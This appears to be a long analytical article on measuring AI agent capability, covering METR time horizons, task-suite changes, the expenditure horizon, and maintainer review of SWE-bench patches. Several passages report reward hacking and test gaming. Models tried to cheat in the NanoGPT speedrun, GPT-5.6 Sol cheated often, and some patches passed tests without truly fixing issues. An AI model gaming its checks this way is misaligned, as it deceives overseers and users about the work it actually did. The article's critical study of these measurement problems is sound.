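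The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Half-hour tasks in METR's suite are, on average, barely harder for an AI than two-minute tasks. A small gain in ability is therefore enough to raise a system's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. Nguyen and Fithian find that systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes have similar success rates at every task length, although the second appears almost two doublings ahead on METR's chart.

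One possible cause of the flat stretch is the time people spend reading instructions, which makes up much of the human time on short tasks. If some of those tasks differ mainly in how much there is to read, their human times will differ more than their difficulty for an AI, which reads almost instantly. The flat stretch may then be a feature of this suite rather than of software work in general.

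To check that the bend isn't just noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. They compared their two models with a straight line that has the same slope for all systems. That line had already done better than METR's published method on 11 of 12 measures, and both new models had better average scores than the line on all 12. But most of the improvement comes from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems the three models almost coincide, so the bend matters little for this year's agents.

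Nguyen and Fithian then skipped the last step of the calculation, which converts ability back into human time, and plotted the ability scores instead. Because these scores have no natural unit, Nguyen and Fithian could shift and stretch the scale to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled scores account for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). They match METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons do.

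METR's number is therefore best read as an ability score expressed in hours. The straight line gives the wrong human time for some systems, but it hardly distorts their abilities, because METR estimates these from all the tasks and the flat stretch covers only some of them. Someone who rejects the conversion into hours still has to explain the steady rise in ability on the suite. But METR's horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 isn't a reliable estimate of the human time at which GPT-4 had an even chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian say that if the true relationship is bent, we shouldn't call METR's figure a time horizon, though it would still be a useful measure of ability.

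Both sets of numbers come from the same passes and failures, so their close match shows only that two ways of summarizing those results agree. It isn't evidence about other tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that tasks longer than the current 30-hour maximum may not continue the straight line. Horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in the agents if there is another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, or stall while the agents kept improving if there is a steep one.

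### Why 50%, and not 99%?

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, which caused alarm on social media. Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar. He argued that reliability is the central problem with generative AI, and that a graph requiring success only half the time doesn't address it. Some commentators worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph by solving nearly everything. Marcus replied that METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at an 80% success threshold, and more at 95%.

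He is right that METR's tasks are long enough to measure the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview, which is about 4 hours and well within their range. But using the 80% horizon solves less of the measurement problem than he suggests, because it is the one that changed by up to 100% when METR tried other curves.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and gives its reasons on its methods page. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them. The result would also change much more if a few tasks were broken or a different curve were fitted.

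For the two agents in the worked example, extending the curves to 99% gives a horizon of about 36 seconds with a slope of 0.6 and about 3.5 minutes with a slope of 0.9. The same difference in slope changes the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.7 and the 99% horizon by a factor of six. Six runs per task are also far too few to measure a 99% success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 95% passes all six runs about 74% of the time, so most of its results would look perfect. And if an agent fails one trivial task in 50 for some unrelated reason, such as a formatting slip, it can't reach 99% on tasks of any length and has no 99% horizon.

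METR is right that its data can't support a 99% horizon, but Marcus can fairly answer that we then don't know how fast agents are becoming reliable. METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is weak. If all agents had the same slope, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two would have to grow at the same rate. A single slope does predict held-out results well, which supports METR's expectation, but it doesn't show whether the curve is accurate at 99%, where failures may have little to do with task length.

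### Which growth curve?

Marcus also warns against assuming that the doubling will continue. He points out that a baby may double its weight in its first four months but doesn't keep growing at that rate throughout childhood.

METR doesn't use release dates when it fits the curves, so its estimate of each horizon doesn't assume any pattern of growth. It then plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates and fits a straight line, which represents exponential growth. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR reports that this line fits much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at a finite date.

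Jonas Moss claims in the title of a February 2026 LessWrong post, which Nguyen and Fithian cite, that METR's data "can't distinguish between trajectories" and that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. That error would be far larger than the factor of two that METR found with its alternative curves. The claim about trajectories is easier to check, and it is largely correct for the trajectories that matter most for forecasts.

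Horizon growth might instead follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which eventually levels off. METR calls this a poor fit because horizon growth shows no sign of slowing, but it adds that small differences in the early data would lead to very different ceilings. That second reason supports Moss. A logistic curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential curve it started on. If the ceiling were 120 hours, the gap would therefore be only 10% at a 12-hour horizon, which is too small to detect when the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

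Steady growth is also hard to distinguish from acceleration. METR's January update estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. That interval excludes the long-run figure of 196 days, so a single straight line doesn't describe the series very well. The faster recent rate could be the start of continuous acceleration or a one-time change of pace, and these imply very different future horizons. Even without further acceleration, a 12-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 44 hours at the long-run rate, and to about 206 hours at the faster rate METR has measured since 2024.

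### Scales without a human unit

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids the problems of converting results into hours by combining many benchmarks into a single score instead. It uses a statistical model similar to item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of individual questions. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an AI model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models score poorly on it.

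This allows Epoch to compare models that were never run on the same benchmark. If an old model was run on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model on the medium one and a hard one, their scores on the medium benchmark put the other two on the same scale. When models saturate the easy benchmark, Epoch can add a harder one without starting again if enough models have been run on both the new benchmark and an older one. The index drew on nearly 40 benchmarks when Epoch introduced it.

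Nguyen and Fithian note, however, that the scores are harder to interpret. A five-point gain has no meaning outside the index, while most people have some idea of what four hours of work is. The index also has its own statistical uncertainty. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives Epoch better-justified error bars and lets it compare models directly. Barry also wrote METR's March note on modelling assumptions.

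METR also has an index, abbreviated MCI. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues describe the index's modelling method in one appendix and give diagnostics for the time horizon in another. An ability score can be useful to METR because it can be estimated without timing anyone, and METR has measured times for very few of its longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated abilities from passes and failures alone and added the human times only afterwards. This approach predicted success nearly as well as their main models.

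OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, proposes a scale that needs no tasks either. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main evaluation data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. This scale can't saturate the way a task suite can. But OpenAI admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value, so perplexity is of little help in judging whether an agent can write a contract.

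People therefore tend to convert such scores back into hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb that others had derived from the models METR has tested: the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on Epoch's index. Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, so a model 15 points higher would have one of 32 hours. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organization 80,000 Hours, similarly used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

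Naam rejects these extrapolated time horizons because they are far longer than the tasks that AI developers' own agents complete reliably. The extrapolations are also statistically uncertain, because the rule that five points amount to a doubling comes from models whose horizons METR could estimate with tasks of up to 30 hours. Todd's estimate is at or beyond that limit, where METR has no tasks to test whether the rule still holds.

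## How much does the choice of tasks change the result?

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% in January 2026, five months after OpenAI released the model, when METR reran it on a larger task suite. The model itself had not changed. A time horizon describes an agent's performance on tasks like those in the suite, so the rules for choosing tasks are as much a part of the measurement as timing how long people take to do them.

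### How a task gets into the suite

METR looks for self-contained, clearly specified tasks that a program can score. Each task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

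Horizons measured on self-contained tasks are probably longer than they would be on ordinary work. An agent starts each run knowing nothing about the project, which matters less when the instructions contain everything it needs. According to METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, quoted by Witkin, none of its tasks requires coordinating or competing with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR thinks dealing with others would make tasks harder. But people at work can also ask a colleague what the client meant, and METR has no tasks in which an agent exchanges several messages with a person. An agent that is good at asking questions gets no credit for it, so for some jobs the measured horizon could be too short.

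Automatic scoring also gives agents an advantage. A program can only check work in a format it was written to handle, so there is less room for open-ended solutions and value judgments. Naam argues that automatic scoring therefore selects for cut-and-dried tasks, even within computer science.

Automatic scoring also favors the kinds of tasks that AI companies train on. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to a pass more likely. Any task that METR can score automatically could also be used for this training. Thomas Kwa of METR concludes that to fully avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the companies' training environments, which is hard.

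The choice of tasks can distort how fast agents appear to improve, as well as how capable they appear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, a set-up that recent training hasn't focused on. That comparison is weak, because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models appeared. Still, time horizons are probably growing faster on automatically scored tasks than on other work, where no one can measure them.

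The suite also has to be affordable. Six runs on each of 228 tasks come to 1,368 runs per agent, and an evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. Kwa says benchmark builders have to trade realism and diversity against the cost of building and running tasks. This makes it hard to include work in which every attempt is expensive, such as training a large model. Leaving out such work probably helps agents too, because they can try many things quickly when a failed attempt costs almost nothing.

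The remaining filter is difficulty. METR mostly writes tasks that current models fail but might manage within a year or two. Imagine 100 real tasks that each take a person eight hours. Today's agents can do 20 of them, agents in two years will be able to do another 50, and the last 30 will still be too hard. If the people building a test suite could predict this perfectly, they would include only those 50. Over the two years, success on the suite would rise from 0% to 100%, while success on the real tasks would rise from 20% to 70%. The suite would understate what today's agents can do, overstate what later agents can do, and show twice the real gain.

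No builder can predict that well, so the real effect must be smaller. But the example shows why a suite may understate what agents can do when it is new and overstate it two years later.

### The January 2026 enlargement

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53, so only 102 of the resulting 228 tasks carried over unchanged. The tasks METR removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that made them easy to reward-hack. METR also replaced its Vivaria platform with Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

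METR then recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. These are some of the changes, with horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

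The new suite gave the oldest models shorter horizons and the newer ones longer horizons, so progress between them looks faster. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the old suite and is 91 times as long on the new one.

Comparisons between similar models also changed. The November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version's on the old suite, but the two are practically equal on the new one. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the old suite and is 1.5 times as long on the new one. Running all models on the same tasks removes some of the noise from comparisons, but evidently a lot remains.

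Some of this change comes from the new software rather than the tasks. To measure the software's effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks and three on the new tasks, using both the old system, Vivaria, and the new one, Inspect. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. On the new tasks, it had a horizon of 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. So the new tasks lengthened o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect, while the new software made hardly any difference on the new tasks.

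Random variation between runs also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on the old set of tasks rose 34%, from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, although METR found no statistically significant difference between its task scores in the two systems. We therefore shouldn't read much into the 7% and 11% changes in the table. The changes for GPT-5 and the November version of GPT-4 are harder to dismiss. METR attributes the changes overall mainly to the tasks and to noise.

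The effect on the trend depends on the starting date:

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models on the new suite. The reused horizons hold the early part of the line in place. GPT-4's lower horizon and the recent models' higher ones then partly offset each other, and the points fit a straight line slightly less well than before. The other two rows don't compare exactly the same models either, though the sets mostly overlap.

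METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. It considers the new suite better and accepts that it is now measuring a slightly different quantity. The new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old confidence interval, but METR cautions that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval shows how much the rate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks.

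"Slightly" seems to describe the change in tasks accurately but to understate its consequences. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes, a year of growth at the rate measured since 2024 would give a horizon of about 54 hours using the old suite's rate and about 93 hours using the new suite's. When ErnestScribbler varied the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, whereas the change of suite in January shortened the recent doubling times by about 20%. All 73 added tasks came from HCAST, which had already supplied most of the longer tasks. A suite that another team drew from other work could easily differ more.

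People base forecasts on these rates. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January update, puts current growth at about 10 times a year, up from about three times a year before 2024. According to the post, this suggests a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, even with growth expected to slow in 2026 or 2027.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

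During 2025, the horizons of the leading models rose through the one-to-four-hour range. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range, so very few tasks determined those models' measured horizons.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes even though it passed roughly 60% of the tasks that take humans between one and two hours. It passed none of the tasks between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the fitted curve. There were only about six such tasks, most of them cybersecurity exercises in which the agent has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A model that was weak at cybersecurity would get a short horizon for that reason alone.

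By a rough calculation, passing one more task can extend a model's horizon by about 10%. The range from one hour to four covers two doublings, so 14 tasks spread evenly over it make seven per doubling. If a model passes nearly everything shorter than its horizon and fails nearly everything longer, each additional task it passes extends the horizon by a seventh of a doubling.

METR's time horizon is easy to game. METR published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and those that take between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are mostly cybersecurity exercises and machine learning engineering. An AI company could write or buy thousands of similar problems and train on them. It might do so even if it didn't care about METR's results, because these skills are commercially valuable and OpenAI has openly said that it targets them in its coding models. The resulting model would be better at such problems, but anyone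 who read its longer horizon as progress in software work generally, let alone in knowledge work, would be misled.

The usual reply is that the trend doesn't depend on those 14 tasks, because horizons have grown exponentially since 2019 and models were working on much shorter tasks for most of that time. Kwa likewise says that individual horizons are imprecise, but that METR can still estimate the rate of improvement because the horizons range over several orders of magnitude. METR has also applied the method to other domains and found similar exponential trends, although the horizons differ a lot. For example, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen.

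That is a good defense of the claim that horizons have been growing exponentially for years. It is a much weaker defense of the claim that growth sped up in 2024 or 2025, because that claim depends on the part of the suite with few tasks. The agreement with other datasets is also weaker evidence if companies train on those domains too, and they have good reason to train on any task a program can score. A dataset that no company had trained for would be better evidence.

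### Running out of hard tasks

The long tasks that METR added for Time Horizon 1.1 briefly made the estimates for strong models more precise. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated and said that METR would have to design even longer tasks.

When METR rated Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", only five of the 228 tasks had human times of 16 hours or more. Suppose all five take exactly 16 hours. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each one has a 16-hour horizon, while an agent with an 80% chance has a horizon of about 79 hours if its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles.

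Five tasks are too few to tell these two agents apart. If we treat the tasks as independent, the first agent will pass four or five of them about 19% of the time, and the second will pass three or fewer about 26% of the time. Running each task six times doesn't help much, because an agent mostly gets the same result each time it runs a task. The fit also uses the other 223 tasks, but a strong agent passes most of them, so they show that its horizon is long but not how long.

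So "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound. We can't use it to say whether Mythos Preview was above or below the trend, because a saturated suite can hide a sudden improvement as easily as a slowdown.

### Tasks that take a week

METR's November 2026 update includes longer, more open-ended tasks. Tasks no longer have to be short enough for an agent of 2025 or 2026 to finish, or to have a single correct result. Some require judgment, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse on these than on coding.

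*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the report, the length of tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Both figures are secondhand and rounded, so they are only a rough guide to what METR measured.

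A working week is about 40 hours, and the longest task in the previous suite took 30, so METR could not have measured a horizon that long without new tasks. But 40 hours is well within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February. We therefore can't tell from the two horizons alone how much agents improved between February and November. The better evidence of improvement is that newer agents pass tasks that older ones fail, which doesn't depend on exactly where a curve crosses 50%.

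The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is similarly hard to interpret. It is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024, and almost the same as the 109 days the original suite had given for that period. These comparisons don't show that progress has slowed since January or that the original suite was right, because the tasks and the models both changed, and in January a change of tasks was enough to move the doubling time by 20 days. It seems safe to say that the recent doubling time has stayed between about three and four months on three versions of the suite, much shorter than the seven months METR found for the whole period since 2019.

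Longer tasks also don't postpone saturation by much. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a suite with tasks twice as long lasts only 3.6 months longer. To last another two years, it would need tasks about 100 times as long. For agents with a 40-hour horizon, that means tasks of 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. METR would have to pay someone for two years to get a single measured time, and the agents it wanted to test would be obsolete before the person finished.

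### Improvement per dollar

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that doesn't need ever longer tasks. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement on an open-ended problem, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The agent achieves more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The budget covers all costs, including the person's working time, the fees for running the agent and the computing power for experiments.

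METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on standardized hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. The task has no pass mark, and a better method could always reduce the time further, so agents can't saturate it as they can a suite with fixed answers.

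METR estimated the cost of human progress by interviewing two of the most active contributors and, separately, having Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% of speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work, so counting only the successful steps would have left out most of the hours.

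METR then gave several models up to $10,000 per run and let them start from the record of March 2026. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

At the highest horizon, $3,300, a person and the agent would each be expected to achieve a speedup of about 1.3%. With larger budgets, people keep finding improvements at about the same cost, while the agent finds few more. The whole history of the speedrun took an estimated $250,000 of human effort, so even the best agent was competitive only up to about 1% of that budget.

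The competition's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project. He praised one low-level optimization by GPT-5.5 but considered most of the other ideas just adjustments of settings. The models also repeatedly tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it finished. So even when a measure has no pass mark, someone still has to decide which improvements are real.

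The agents look much less impressive in this result than in the time horizon, although it concerns the kind of machine learning work that METR's suite emphasizes. This may be partly because METR started the agents from a heavily optimized program, after dozens of people had already found the easy improvements. Starting from an earlier record would probably have made the agents look better, but it would also have let them reuse improvements that were already public.

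The human price, meaning what a person charges for a 1% improvement, is another weak point, and METR stresses that it is very uncertain. Once an agent stops improving, its expenditure horizon is roughly that price multiplied by its total percentage improvement. If people needed eight hours for each 1% instead of 16, the best agent's horizon would fall by about half. The time horizon also depends on human times, but here there is only one task, so errors can't average out across tasks.

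METR also tested no models newer than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and it tested them only working without a person. A researcher who gives an agent the jobs it does cheaply and does the rest themselves might get more done for the same money than either would alone. METR thinks this is plausible but not certain, because in some of its earlier work people with AI did worse than people without it.

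## Is work that passes the tests good enough to use?

Whoever writes an automatic test decides, before seeing the work, which behavior to check, which inputs to try and how exact the result has to be. A program then applies those decisions to every submission, which makes scoring fast and consistent. But nobody can foresee every submission, so bad work can pass and good work can fail.

SWE-bench Verified tests agents on 500 issues that developers have already fixed in open-source Python projects. The agent gets an issue and the code as it was before the fix, and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch has to pass all of the tests, which the agent never sees. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The rest pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which shows that it broke nothing they cover.

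The developers who wrote the original fix also wrote most of these tests, to check that fix, not every possible one. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWEPatchTest* that tests can fail on the faulty program and pass on the reference fix, yet still accept incorrect patches or reject correct ones. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,962 small artificial bugs planted in patched code from SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests caught 77% of them. Some of the bugs they missed may have been harmless, since not every small change to a program affects what it does.

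### Code that works but isn't finished

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. METR scored the agent's patches with the tests from the original fixes, a method it calls algorithmic scoring. In a second method, holistic review, its staff then read a sample of the patches and judged whether the projects could merge them (accept them into the main code) without substantial extra work.

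The agent passed the tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 patches, of which four had passed, and considered none of the 15 ready to merge. These are the problems it found:

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
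| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

For one issue, the agent had to write a function that cuts up a string without splitting characters such as emoji, which can consist of several parts. Its function did the same as the human-written one, but was longer, did not use an existing function that would have done part of the work, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

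The four patches that passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the whole job, so a patch that isn't mergeable can still be useful. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. The patches that passed therefore needed less work on average, although METR describes its repair times as very rough.

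Four patches is a very small sample. If half of all test-passing patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would still include no mergeable patches about 6% of the time. METR's staff also don't maintain these projects, and both projects have stricter standards than most software projects.

### What maintainers would merge

In March, METR (2026) published a larger study in which four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would with a real contribution. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. It asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

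METR also gave the reviewers 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all of them, but the reviewers accepted only 68%, so some of their objections to the agents' patches must reflect ordinary disagreement between reviewers. To adjust for this, METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without it, the share is larger, since METR's counts imply that the agents passed the tests on about 56% of the problems and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 21%.

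The adjustment is uncertain because, with only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted share of test-passing patches that maintainers would reject runs from about a third to just over half, so the gap remains even at the low end.

Style explains only part of the gap. Many patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code, and some passed every test without properly fixing the issue.

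METR then calculated time horizons from the same patches, once with the tests and once with the maintainers' decisions as the definition of success:

| Model | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

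Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon shrinks by a factor of six, much more than its success rate does, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If an agent's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of human time, a drop from 56% to 21% corresponds to about 2.6 doublings, or a factor of six.

The individual values are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, its human times are estimates, and some of the horizons lie outside the range of the data. METR also seems to have fitted the second set of curves to the maintainers' unadjusted decisions. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a 50% merge rate is a harder target than it looks, at about three quarters of the original developers' rate. We also can't simply divide METR's main horizons by six, because those come from tasks that METR designed for automatic scoring, which leave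 less for a reviewer to object to.

METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't do better. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also have helped, since an agent can hardly be expected to infer everything a maintainer cares about.

Models can violate a requirement even when the instructions state it. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes requirements from real code reviews and adds a separate test for each. In one review, a contributor had added a feature by changing a public interface, and the reviewer objected that this would break other people's programs. A test of the feature passes whether or not the old interface still works, so a second test has to check the old interface. Four models attempted 303 such tasks with the requirement in writing. Of the 644 patches that passed the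 functional tests, 221, or 34%, violated the requirement.

So telling agents what reviewers want doesn't fully solve the problem. But 34% is probably too high for ordinary issues, because He and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which a natural fix can violate the requirement.

How much agent work gets merged also depends on who reviews it. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology examined 25,264 pull requests (proposed changes) that agents submitted on GitHub between May and July 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), developers merged about 81% of them. In most cases a single developer read the agent's code, made any necessary fixes and merged it. This is compatible with METR's much lower figure, because METR's maintainers judged patches as submitted, for projects that many people depend on. A developer who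 wants a feature for a small project and is willing to edit a few lines can use a lot of work that scikit-learn's maintainers would send back.

### Correct work that fails

Tests also reject good patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the problems.

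In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. For one issue, they import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the description leaves out. One fix to the mathematics library SymPy addressed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the agent covers only one.

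About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could pass them without having already seen the solutions, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so most of its failures could have come from flawed problems. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the solutions in training. It also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from memory, so a higher score near the top of the scale could reflect better recall.

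This seems to conflict with METR's maintainer study, which checked rejected patches for 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue. But METR had not chosen those patches systematically, while OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing. A weak agent usually fails because its code is wrong. As agents improve, they stop failing the sound problems, so flawed ones make up a growing share of the failures. OpenAI's method also couldn't reveal overly lenient tests on the other 362 problems, which o3 solved consistently and nobody audited. A benchmark can easily be too strict on the problems agents fail and too lenient on those they pass.

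When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed each candidate problem, including these, to remove this kind of flaw.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

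The best pass rate on those tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that check too little, so that an incomplete solution passes. Even if the model passed all of those, by the engineers' count it must also have passed some tasks with other faults, such as tests that demand details the task doesn't state. It may have guessed those details or remembered them.

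So a broken task can raise or lower a score. The two kinds of error may partly cancel out in the total, but we can't assume they do so equally for all models.

### Three horizons for one model

The frequent cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far a scoring rule can move a result. In June 2026, METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
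|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. By comparison, the choice of curve changed the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5. The treatment of cheating has such a large effect because the suite has few long tasks. When METR leaves out the runs with cheating, it has no data for several of the tasks that reveal most about a strong model.

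Leaving out runs in which the agent cheated probably favors the model. If an agent is more likely to cheat on tasks it can't do honestly, most of the runs left out would otherwise have been failures.

Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for measuring how much usable work an agent delivers, because a client who discovered the cheating would reject the work. The 11.3-hour figure probably understates what the model could do if it tried honestly, although any cheating METR missed would push the figure up.

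METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. It based this mostly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and little on the horizon, which was meant to inform the judgement.

### Can people review enough work, and would it change the trend?

Holistic review is slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree. Tests can score a new model within hours, while METR had to recruit maintainers by email and pay them by the hour. Those maintainers still rejected 32% of patches their own projects had accepted. Skilled reviewers are also in demand elsewhere. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, relaying an Ars Technica report on a Harvard study, says that the time needed to merge code rose by 49% after companies introduced coding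 agents.

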